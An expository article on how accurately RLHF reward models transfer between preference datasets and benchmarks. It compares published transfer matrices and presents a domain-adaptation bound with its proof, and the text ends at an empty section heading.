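# Reward-Model Accuracy Across Preference Datasets, Compared With Domain-Adaptation Bounds

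## What does it mean to test a reward model on another dataset?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns numerical scores to responses to a prompt, with higher scores for responses people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, so the reward model has to learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response a judge preferred. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such data as a proxy for an objective that no one can specify precisely.

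A reward model is soon used on response pairs unlike those it was trained on. The language model changes during RLHF, and so do the responses to be scored. Developers also apply reward models trained on public preference datasets to other kinds of request. To measure the effect, researchers train a reward model on one dataset, the source, and count how often it picks the preferred response in another, the target. A benchmark such as RewardBench, a fixed collection of pairs meant only for testing, is also a target. Accuracy is usually lower on the target than on the source, and it would be useful to predict the drop before testing.

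### Scores, probabilities and accuracy

A typical reward model is a language model with one extra linear layer, as Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, describe it. The layer outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The model scores each response separately, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that $y$ beats $y'$:

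$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any prediction.

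Training consists of adjusting the model to make the recorded choices probable. For a pair in which $y^+$ beat $y^-$, the log loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

and training minimizes its average over the source pairs. The loss is close to zero when the preferred response is far ahead, and it grows without limit as the rejected response pulls ahead.

Transfer studies mostly report pairwise accuracy, a cruder measure than the loss. It is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose that in four test pairs the preferred response leads by 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and −1.0 points. The model then gives the recorded choices probabilities of 0.88, 0.62, 0.52 and 0.27, and the losses are 0.13, 0.47, 0.64 and 1.31, which average 0.64. Accuracy is 75% because three of the four leads are positive. If every score doubles, accuracy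 stays at 75%, but the average loss rises to 0.76 because the model is wrong by a wider margin on the fourth pair.

### Where the pairs come from

The same few datasets recur throughout the transfer literature, and they differ in who wrote the texts and who judged them.

The AI company Anthropic created HH-RLHF, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpful part, they asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response, so the dataset treats the other response as the preferred one. The crowdworkers largely decided for themselves what "helpful"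 and "harmful" meant. When Anthropic's researchers labeled a sample, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

The preferences in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) come from OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than human judges. The dataset contains about 64,000 instructions from six public datasets, each answered by four models from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and comparing the scores of two answers to the same instruction gives a preference.

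In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the HelpSteer3 dataset from prompts that users had typed into ChatGPT and new responses from 17 other models. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale, with specialists for science, code and languages other than English. The team threw out pairs on which the judges strongly disagreed.

Chatbot Arena and SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) both use volunteers' votes. Visitors to the Arena website typed a prompt, saw answers from two language models and voted for one. Reddit users wrote all the text in SHP, both questions and comments, and the comment with the higher vote score counts as preferred. SHP includes only pairs in which the preferred comment was posted after the other one, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes.

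*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is a safety dataset. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, with 19 categories of harm in mind, and fine-tuned Llama models wrote the responses. People and an AI system annotated the results jointly, with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The origin of the last dataset, RAIL, is less clear. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a harmlessness dataset and describes its labels as based on several responsible-AI criteria. Its cited source for the dataset is *RAIL in the Wild* (Verma, Prasun and colleagues, 2025), which applies eight such criteria to conversations with Anthropic's model Claude but contains no preference pairs. The pairs probably come from RAIL-HH-10K, a dataset of about the right size from the same lab, Responsible AI Labs. Neither paper identifies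 who wrote RAIL's prompts and responses.

Le and colleagues measured how far six of these collections differ in something as plain as length:

| Dataset | Mean prompt length (tokens) | Mean length of preferred response (tokens) | Pairs in which the preferred response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 162 | 56 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | 565 | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | 182 | 275 | 56% |
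| HH-RLHF, harmless | 149 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 61 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | 137 | 47 | 34% |

A rule that always picks the longer response would beat guessing on the three helpfulness datasets and do worse than guessing on the three harmlessness datasets. The table doesn't show why. The judges may have applied different standards, or they may have applied the same standards to different material, since a short refusal is often the better answer to a dangerous request but seldom to a harmless one.

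### What changes between two datasets

To keep those explanations apart it helps to split a dataset in two. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the probability $P(x,y,y')$ that a record drawn from the dataset has prompt $x$, winner $y$ and loser $y'$. The comparison distribution is how often each prompt and unordered pair of responses appears, whichever response won:

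$$\tilde P(x,\{y,y'\}) \propto P(x,y,y') + P(x,y',y)$$

The labeling rule, which they call the conditional preference distribution, is the probability that one response beats the other, given the prompt and the pair. Write $w$ for the share of all records in which $y$ beat $y'$ on this prompt, and $l$ for the share in which it lost to $y'$. Then the labeling rule gives $y$ the probability

$$\omega = \frac{w}{w + l}$$

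If a dataset of 1,000 records contains a pair ten times, and response $a$ wins seven of those comparisons, the comparison distribution gives the pair a weight of 1% and the labeling rule gives $a$ a 70% probability of winning. No reward model can have an expected accuracy above 70% on that pair, because its scores are fixed and the judges disagree. Most real datasets contain a given pair only once, with a single verdict, so the labeling rule must be inferred from many pairs together.

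The split also shows what training on the source does. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected Bradley–Terry loss equals

$$C + Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim \tilde P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega \,\|\, \sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

where $C$ does not depend on the model, $Z$ is a positive constant, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the model's probability equals the labeling rule's. Training therefore fits the labeling rule on average over the pairs that the source happens to contain. A pair that never occurs there has weight zero, and the model can be wrong about it at no cost in training.

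When no set of scores can reproduce the labeling rule, the best-fitting reward model also depends on the mix of comparisons in the source, even if the judges' preferences never change. Suppose judges prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$, each by nine to one. Scores put the three responses in an order, so the model must get at least one of these preferences wrong or tied. Under the log loss, it is the one that appears least often in the source. In a simulation with 131,072 training comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found an average error in the predicted probabilities of about 0.03 when scores could represent the labeling rule and about 0.07 when they could not.

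Two datasets can differ in two ways. The first is covariate shift, in which the comparison distribution changes but the labeling rule stays the same. The rule takes the prompt as an input, so labelers who want brevity in a news summary and detail in a Reddit summary are still following a single rule. Lin and colleagues set up an approximate case by training reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of news articles that the same labelers had judged. In another experiment, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new responses with versions of Llama 3, and had GPT-4 judge them using UltraFeedback's protocol.

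Labeling-rule shift means that the same pair would be labeled differently in the two datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF isolates this shift because its helpfulness and harmlessness labels cover the same prompts and responses. A detailed answer to a request for help with a burglary can be preferred for helpfulness and rejected for harmlessness, even though the distribution of comparisons is unchanged. The cause is harder to identify in HH-RLHF, where Bai and colleagues found that models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. Opposed labeling criteria would produce that result, but the prompts also differ, and a model that had only learned to favor long answers could fall below 50% too.

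Most comparisons between public datasets differ in several ways. Le and colleagues say that prompts, responses and labeling policies all vary at once in their experiments, and that they cannot attribute the losses to any one of them. The same ambiguity appears within HelpSteer3. Annotators from one contractor gave mostly firm verdicts on general, science and code prompts, while annotators from another gave mostly hedged ones on multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their annotators differently, which would be a difference in the labeling rule, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality, which would be a difference in the comparison distribution. When two datasets share no pairs, covariate shift is a hypothesis about how the judges of one would have labeled the pairs of the other, and the direct way to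 check it is to have some pairs relabeled.

### Two measures of loss

Researchers usually collect their results in a transfer matrix, a table of accuracies with training datasets as rows and test datasets as columns. Here is one with made-up numbers:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 70% | 75% |
| Trained on B | 72% | 85% |

The source-relative drop is a model's accuracy on the source test set minus its accuracy on the target test set. For the model trained on A and tested on B, the drop is 70 − 75 = −5 points, so the model appears to have gained from the move. The target-relative gap compares two models on the target test set. It is the accuracy of a model trained on the target minus the accuracy of the source-trained model. Here it is 85 − 75 = 10 points, a substantial loss. From B to A the signs are reversed, with a drop of 85 − 72 = 13 points and a gap of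 70 − 72 = −2 points.

The drop measures how much a score on the source test set overstates accuracy on the target. It also depends on the difficulty of the two test sets, which has nothing to do with transfer. A dataset like HelpSteer3, whose makers removed the contested pairs, is likely to be easier to predict than one that kept them. The gap accounts for the target's difficulty by comparing two models on the same target pairs. Subtracting the drop from the gap gives the difference between the two diagonal entries of the matrix, here 15 points in one direction and −15 in the other. For a fixed target, ranking sources by the gap is the same as ranking them by accuracy on that target, while ranking them by the drop can favor a source where models had low accuracy even on its own test set.

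The gap has its own weakness, because it depends on how much target data was available to train the reference model. Le and colleagues list training splits ranging from 7,862 pairs for RAIL to 115,396 for the helpful part of HH-RLHF. A negative gap may mean only that the target dataset was small or noisy. Le and colleagues also study reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, so they divide the shortfall into a part caused by weak labels and a part that remains when the source-trained model is trained on the dataset's original labels, or "gold-trained". The second part is the target-relative gap as defined here.

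Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory that studies models that learn from one distribution (the source) and have to perform on another (the target). Its basic result bounds target error by the sum of source error, a distance between the two distributions, and a term for disagreement between their labels. For preference pairs, the distance is between the distributions of comparisons, so researchers can estimate it from prompts and responses alone, but they need target preferences to estimate the disagreement term. A common version of that term is the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can reach. Between the helpfulness and harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, the distance is zero, and the joint error grows with the number of pairs on which the labels conflict. The actual target error may be far below the bound. Because the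 bound relates target error to source error, it directly limits the source-relative drop. Using it to limit the target-relative gap also requires knowing how well a target-trained model does.

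## How much accuracy do reward models lose on other datasets and benchmarks?

Le and colleagues trained reward models on six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested every model on all three datasets in its category. Their experiments, from 2026, use two base models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Each reward model went through its source data three times, and the team used no target pairs for training or tuning. These are the accuracies of the gold-trained Llama models in percent, with the number of test pairs in parentheses:

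| Trained on | HelpSteer3 (915) | HH-RLHF, helpful (2,332) | UltraFeedback (1,728) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

| Trained on | HH-RLHF, harmless (2,298) | PKU-SafeRLHF (1,222) | RAIL (973) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 72.5 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 | 89.3 | 81.2 |
| RAIL | 70.2 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

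Le and colleagues describe their accuracies as means over three random seeds, with standard deviations below 0.8 points, but the numbers look like results from single runs. All 36 gold-trained accuracies across the two base models match a whole number of correct test pairs. For example, 79.34% on HelpSteer3 is 726 out of 915. A mean of three runs would match a whole number only about a third of the time. Standard errors calculated from the size of the test sets are a safer guide to precision, and they range from roughly 0.5 to 1.6 points.

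Both measures of loss follow by subtraction. The figures below, in points, are a calculation from the published accuracies before rounding:

| Source → target | Llama: drop | Llama: gap | Qwen: drop | Qwen: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 → HH-RLHF, helpful | 18.4 | 11.7 | 20.8 | 12.9 |
| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful → HelpSteer3 | 4.9 | 11.6 | 6.0 | 13.9 |
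| HH-RLHF, helpful → UltraFeedback | 1.2 | 5.8 | −3.9 | 2.2 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| UltraFeedback → HH-RLHF, helpful | 12.6 | 8.0 | 14.4 | 8.3 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless → PKU-SafeRLHF | −20.1 | −3.4 | −20.5 | −5.2 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless → RAIL | −17.7 | 0.8 | −14.7 | 4.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → HH-RLHF, harmless | 24.4 | 7.7 | 23.5 | 8.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → RAIL | 8.1 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 10.5 |
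| RAIL → HH-RLHF, harmless | 20.8 | 2.3 | 22.4 | 3.1 |
| RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF | −5.4 | −7.2 | −3.4 | −7.3 |

Llama's accuracy drops range from 1.2 to 24.4 points, excluding the three transfers where accuracy rose. Its gaps never exceed 11.7 points, because much of a large drop can come from a difficult target. For example, the RAIL-trained model falls from 91.1% on RAIL to 70.2% on the harmless part of HH-RLHF, but a model trained on those harmless pairs gets only 72.5%, so training on RAIL instead accounts for only about two points of the drop. The two measures have the same mean over a complete matrix, because each diagonal accuracy enters both sums equally often. For Llama that mean is 4.9 points.

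The losses also depend on the direction of transfer. On RAIL, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gets 81.2%, 9.9 points below the 91.1% of RAIL's own model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the RAIL-trained model gets 96.5%, 7.2 points above the 89.3% of that dataset's own model. A symmetric distance between the datasets can't explain this difference by itself. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either, because PKU-SafeRLHF has more than three times as many training pairs as RAIL.

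On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model trained on HH-RLHF's harmless pairs also beats the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, by 3.4 points. A model of the same size can therefore score higher here than the target-trained model, which Le and colleagues call a "strong ceiling".

Qwen3-8B gives nearly the same results. All twelve of its gaps have the same sign as Llama's, and the two sets of gaps correlate at 0.96. The largest differences are just under four points. For five of the six targets, the same foreign source is better for both base models. The exception is UltraFeedback, where HelpSteer3 is better for Llama and the helpful part of HH-RLHF is better for Qwen. The evidence is limited to two base models of about the same size, but it suggests that the losses come mostly from the datasets.

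### Separating the transfer loss from the cost of weak labels

Le and colleagues mainly study whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels. They split each training set in half and train a small model, such as Llama-3.2-1B, on the original labels of one half. The small model then labels the other half, and the 8B model learns from those labels.

To divide the shortfall on a target between the change of dataset and the weak labels, the team compares the resulting model with a gold-trained one of the same size from the same source. Write $A_T(m)$ for the accuracy of model $m$ on the target, $g_T$ and $g_S$ for the models gold-trained on the target and the source, and $w_S$ for the model trained on weak labels from the source. Then

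$$A_T(g_T) - A_T(w_S) = \underbrace{A_T(g_T) - A_T(g_S)}_{\text{gold-transfer gap}} + \underbrace{A_T(g_S) - A_T(w_S)}_{\text{cost of weak labels}}$$

Between HelpSteer3 and the helpful part of HH-RLHF, Llama's accuracy drops from 72.64% to 60.98% with the change of dataset, and to 54.42% when the labels are also weak. The total loss is 18.22 points, of which the change of dataset accounts for 11.66 and the weak labels for 6.56.

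The gold-transfer gap averages 5.22 points over all 24 transfers, twelve for each base model. Standard training on weak labels adds 1.15 points, so the change of dataset accounts for about four fifths of the total shortfall. Weak labels lower accuracy by about the same amount on the source's own test set, 1.01 points on average. The other training methods the team tried add between 0.23 and 2.83 points to the gold-transfer gap. The team doesn't specify whether it trained the gold models on one half of the training data or both. If it used both, part of the loss attributed to weak labels comes from having less data.

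The mean gap is 5.22 points overall, but 8.4 for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. Within harmlessness, negative gaps on PKU-SafeRLHF offset losses of up to ten points elsewhere. Every transfer in the matrix stays within one category, so the matrix does not cover transfer from helpfulness to harmlessness, where Bai and colleagues found accuracy far below chance.

*MASPRM* (2025) found losses of similar size in task success. It tested a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution to guide the search for an answer. The reward model learned from one dataset and then guided a small language model on another of the same kind (both mathematics, or both knowledge and reading). The system's success rate was 3.7 to 9.3 points lower than with a reward model trained on the target dataset, with a mean loss of 5.8 points. Because these points measure task success rather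 than reward-model accuracy, the mean's closeness to 5.22 is partly a coincidence.

### An earlier matrix

In 2024, Lin and colleagues published a matrix with fewer sources and more varied targets. They were comparing ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that a language model acquires through direct preference training, and only the ordinary ones matter here. Three of their targets are new. Nectar has prompts from several public collections and GPT-4 as judge, WebGPT has answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and the summarization set has summaries of Reddit posts. People judged the last two. The matrix below is for reward models built on Gemma-2B, a small model from Google:

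| Trained on | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Arena | Nectar | WebGPT | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7 | 58.0 | 74.4 | 69.7 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 68.9 | 59.5 | 55.2 |
| Arena | 66.2 | 54.2 | 74.1 | 67.8 | 59.1 | 58.7 |

The study generally averaged results over three seeds, but it reports these individual accuracies without standard deviations. Their row means also differ from the study's summary by up to about a point. Lin and colleagues list the sizes of the datasets but not the test splits.

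For the three datasets that serve as both source and target, the mean gap is 10.1 points. The losses again depend on direction. The model trained on UltraFeedback is as accurate on Arena as Arena's own model (74.4% against 74.1%), but the model trained on Arena is 11.5 points less accurate on UltraFeedback than UltraFeedback's own. Here dataset size may well be the reason, since UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs in this study and Arena about 22,000. Models trained on the other two datasets do worst on HH-RLHF, with accuracies of 54.2% and 58.0%, not far above guessing.

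Larger base models raised accuracy on the source and on the targets by similar amounts. The drop, averaged over the three sources, is 10.6 points for Gemma-2B, 10.2 for Gemma-7B and 10.3 for Mistral-7B. HH-RLHF has by far the smallest drop with all three base models, between 3.4 and 6.7 points, because accuracy on its own test set is low to begin with. It is not the best source, since on the four targets it shares with UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B averages 62.7% when trained on HH-RLHF and 67.2% when trained on UltraFeedback.

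### Benchmarks

A benchmark has no training set, so there is no target-trained model to serve as a reference, and only the drop can be calculated. Lin and colleagues ran the same three Gemma-2B models on RewardBench:

| Trained on | Chat Easy | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 95.8 | 46.6 | 52.4 | 83.0 | 69.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 89.3 | 40.4 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
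| Arena | 89.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 62.0 | 56.3 |

All three models are below 50% on Chat Hard, which contains pairs that are easy to misjudge, and the Arena-trained model is also far below 50% on Safety. Accuracy below 50% means that a model scores the rejected response higher more often than not. The models trained on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF have almost the same mean accuracy but differ by 22 points on Safety, probably because HH-RLHF includes comparisons about harm. A benchmark average can therefore hide most of the effect of changing the training data.

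RewardBench has also become much less useful. Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that the strongest models had almost no room left to improve on it, and that some of its content favors certain training sets. GPT-4 decided which response counted as correct for some Chat Hard prompts, which helps reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. This bias could explain why UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, does best on Chat Hard in the table above, though the result may have other causes.

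#### Choosing among four responses

In two newer benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and RMGAP, the reward model scores four responses to a prompt and is correct only if the right one gets the highest score. Random guessing is therefore correct 25% of the time, compared with 50% on benchmarks that use pairs of responses, so scores from the two kinds of benchmark aren't directly comparable.

They are related, however. With $N$ responses, the right one has to beat $N-1$ others. Let $e$ be the average error rate over these comparisons. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error rates, which is $(N-1)e$, and the probability of no error can't exceed the average accuracy on a single comparison. So

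$$1-(N-1)e \;\le\; \text{best-of-}N\text{ accuracy} \;\le\; 1-e$$

The lower limit applies if the errors never fall on the same prompt, and the upper limit if they always do. If pairwise accuracy is 90%, accuracy on four responses can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The lower limit falls to zero once the pairwise error reaches one third. To guarantee 90% on four responses, a model would need a pairwise accuracy of about 96.7%.

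The best scalar reward model on RMGAP has a pairwise accuracy of 70.0%, which guarantees an accuracy of only 10% when it must choose the correct response from four. Its actual accuracy on that task is 49.2%, higher than the 34% expected if its errors were independent, so its errors cluster on the same prompts.

A reward model that is more accurate on pairs can be worse at picking the best of several responses. Le and colleagues used UltraFeedback to test models trained on weak labels. With standard training, the model that learned from HH-RLHF's helpful pairs scored slightly higher than the HelpSteer3 model on pairs (70.3% against 69.6%) but slightly lower at picking the best of four responses (44.2% against 45.2%). The model trained on UltraFeedback itself scored 76.4% and 53.6%, so the transfer loss was six to seven points on pairs and eight to nine on four responses.

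#### RewardBench 2 and the choice of training data

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are unreleased requests from real chatbot users. Five domains use the four-way choice. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and uses a different scoring rule. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench, but a model with 90% pairwise accuracy could lose that much from the change of format alone, so the drop can't be read as a transfer loss.

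The team also trained 120 reward models of its own, which allows a comparison of training sets on the same target. One training set was a mix of 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, from the Tülu 3 project. The other was a set of about 80,000 pairs that the company Skywork AI selected from public datasets. These are the results for models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training data | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Mean |
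|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 75.4 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
| Skywork | 62.5 | 38.1 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Both | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |

Reward models trained on the Tülu data and those trained on the Skywork data have mean scores about one point apart. But training on Tülu gives a score 13 points higher on factuality, while training on Skywork gives a score 16 points higher on Focus, which tests whether the model can recognize an off-topic answer. Training on both datasets gave a higher mean than training on either alone for every base model on which the team compared them.

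The base model mattered about as much. Among base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the mean with the combined data ranged from 64.9% for the plain Llama 8B to 73.3% for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B. Malik and colleagues tried several settings for each combination and report the best run, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

#### RMGAP and sensitivity to the request

The strongest reward models now do well on RewardBench 2. In an updated table by Malik and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks first with 84.1%. The same model scores 46.6% on RMGAP, which also uses four responses.

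Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 requests in different styles, for instance formal and terse or casual and long. A language model then rewrote each request in four ways, so that each response was right for one version and wrong for the other three. For example, a request to define armed robbery became a request for a precise legal definition in one version and for a talk to teenagers in another. A reward model that gave each response a fixed score for quality and ignored the request would get exactly 50% when choosing between two responses and 25% when choosing among four, so a model can beat those scores only by taking the request into account.

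Among 24 model configurations, the large language model Qwen3-235B had the highest four-way accuracy, 49.27%, when asked to rank all four responses. The much smaller scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, and scored 49.16% on the four-way choice. The models' rankings also often changed with the wording of the request. Zhou and Li wrote three phrasings of every request, and the Skywork model ranked the four responses identically under all three in only 58% of cases, while Qwen3-235B did so in 16%.

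Language models wrote all the responses and rewritten requests in RMGAP, so the scores might differ on text written by real users. The low scores still show that a high rank on one benchmark is weak evidence of accuracy on another. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 leads the Qwen version by almost six points on RewardBench 2 but trails it by 2.5 points on RMGAP.

#### Human votes and computer tasks

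Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, report that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked first on RewardBench in October 2024. Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, tested it on 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena. On the difficult prompts, it agreed with the voters 56.6% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a baseline that uses only length and 66.6% for the best reward model. But the Skywork model was much better than the length baseline at picking out objectively correct answers, with a mean accuracy of 56% against 46%. It had evidently learned something useful that doesn't match the voters' preferences.

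The newest of these suites, from July 2026, tests reward models for agents that operate a computer. According to *OSReward* (2026), a reward model needs about 90% binary accuracy to be useful in training, and only the best commercial language models come close. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 89.7%, and the weakest models were about twenty points behind. A different model leads on balanced accuracy, which weights successes and failures equally. Most of the judges tested are general language models with no single preference dataset as their source, so these results can't be entered in a transfer matrix.

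*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during RLHF a reward model scores only responses by the language model being trained, to the prompts chosen for that training. Accuracy on even a well-made benchmark can mislead if the benchmark's prompts and responses differ substantially from these. Malik and colleagues saw this with a reward model trained only on Skywork data. When they used it for RLHF on prompts from the Tülu mix, the resulting language model did significantly worse on other tests than the reward model's RewardBench 2 score would suggest.

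### Overlap between training sets and benchmarks

All these comparisons assume that the test pairs are new to the model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual check is to search the training and test prompts for shared runs of text, such as eight consecutive words.

Liu and colleagues found that around 5,000 prompts in their Skywork training set might overlap with RewardBench. An older public collection of 700,000 pairs also had overlaps. The Skywork overlap could be accidental, because language models wrote the prompts for almost three quarters of the pairs and can reproduce text they have read. When the team removed the suspect pairs and retrained, the RewardBench scores rose slightly. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues measured 75.8% for the original 27B model and 75.3% for the retrained version. These results show no sign that the overlap had inflated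 the score. A shared prompt helps a model less than a shared pair does, because the model still has to judge responses it hasn't seen.

Preference datasets also overlap. Nectar takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, which are two of the three training sources in the matrix by Lin and colleagues. Reward models trained on Arena, the third source, also do fairly well on Nectar, so the overlap probably isn't the main reason for the good scores. But it still makes the Nectar column a poor measure of transfer to new prompts.

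RewardBench 2 uses previously unreleased prompts to avoid testing models on prompts they have already seen. Malik and colleagues also checked the prompts against twenty common language model tests and found no overlap in the final set. They did not check the training sets of reward models, however, and later models could be trained on the prompts once they are public.

Overlap with the base model's training data is harder to rule out. HH-RLHF has been public since 2022, and Llama, Qwen and Gemma may all have been trained on parts of it before they were trained as reward models. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't control for this because the base models' training data is secret. In such cases, researchers sometimes check for overlap by altering the test questions slightly and seeing whether accuracy falls. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Le and colleagues report such a check, so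 their matrices may understate the loss on pairs that are also new to the base model.

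## What do divergence bounds promise for preference pairs?

Domain-adaptation theory deals mostly with classifiers, such as a spam filter trained on one person's email and used on another's. A reward model also acts as a classifier if only the order of its scores matters. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ and $y'$, set

$$h_r(x,y,y') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x,y) > r(x,y') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

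and let the label be 1 if the judge preferred $y$ and 0 if the judge preferred $y'$. The classifier's error rate is then one minus pairwise accuracy. Swapping the two responses flips both the prediction and the label, so the error doesn't depend on which response comes first (ignoring ties). Write $\varepsilon_S(r)$ and $\varepsilon_T(r)$ for the error rates on source and target.

Judges often disagree about a pair, and the theory allows for this. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) lets the labeling function take any value between 0 and 1, so its value for a pair can be the probability that a judge prefers the first response. The error on a pair is then the probability that a judge picks the response the model scored lower. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) also uses random labels, to cover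 noise and hidden influences.

### The bound and its proof

An obvious measure of the distance between two datasets is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of pairs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove a bound with it, but point out that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples and that it counts differences that don't affect any model in the class. The sampling problem is severe for preference data because two random halves of one dataset may share almost no pairs, in which case the total variation between the samples would be close to its maximum.

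Their replacement looks only at sets of pairs on which two reward functions disagree. Let $\mathrm{dis}_S(r,r')$ be the share of source pairs in which $r$ and $r'$ favor different responses, and $\mathrm{dis}_T(r,r')$ the same share for target pairs. The divergence is

$$d = 2\,\sup_{r,r'}\big|\mathrm{dis}_S(r,r') - \mathrm{dis}_T(r,r')\big|$$

where the supremum, in effect the maximum, covers all pairs of reward functions in the class. The usual name is the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence, and its values run from 0 to 2. The bound is

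$$\varepsilon_T(r) \le \varepsilon_S(r) + \tfrac12 d + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{r'}\big[\varepsilon_S(r') + \varepsilon_T(r')\big]$$

The proof takes three steps. Let $r^*$ be the reward function that attains the joint error $\lambda$. If $r$ picks the wrong response in a target pair, then either $r^*$ also picks the wrong one or the two functions disagree, so

$$\varepsilon_T(r) \le \varepsilon_T(r^*) + \mathrm{dis}_T(r,r^*)$$

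By the definition of $d$, their disagreement can't grow by more than $\tfrac12 d$ between source and target:

$$\mathrm{dis}_T(r,r^*) \le \mathrm{dis}_S(r,r^*) + \tfrac12 d$$

And if they disagree on a source pair, one of them must be wrong about it:

$$\mathrm{dis}_S(r,r^*) \le \varepsilon_S(r) + \varepsilon_S(r^*)$$

Chaining the three inequalities gives the bound, because the two errors of $r^*$ add up to $\lambda$. The first and last steps use the triangle inequality, which also holds when the labels are probabilities.

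The proof does not depend on how $r$ was trained, so the bound holds for every reward function in the class. Swapping source and target leaves $d$ and $\lambda$ unchanged, so the drop in accuracy from source to target is at most $\tfrac12 d+\lambda$ whichever dataset is the source.

### Longer or more correct

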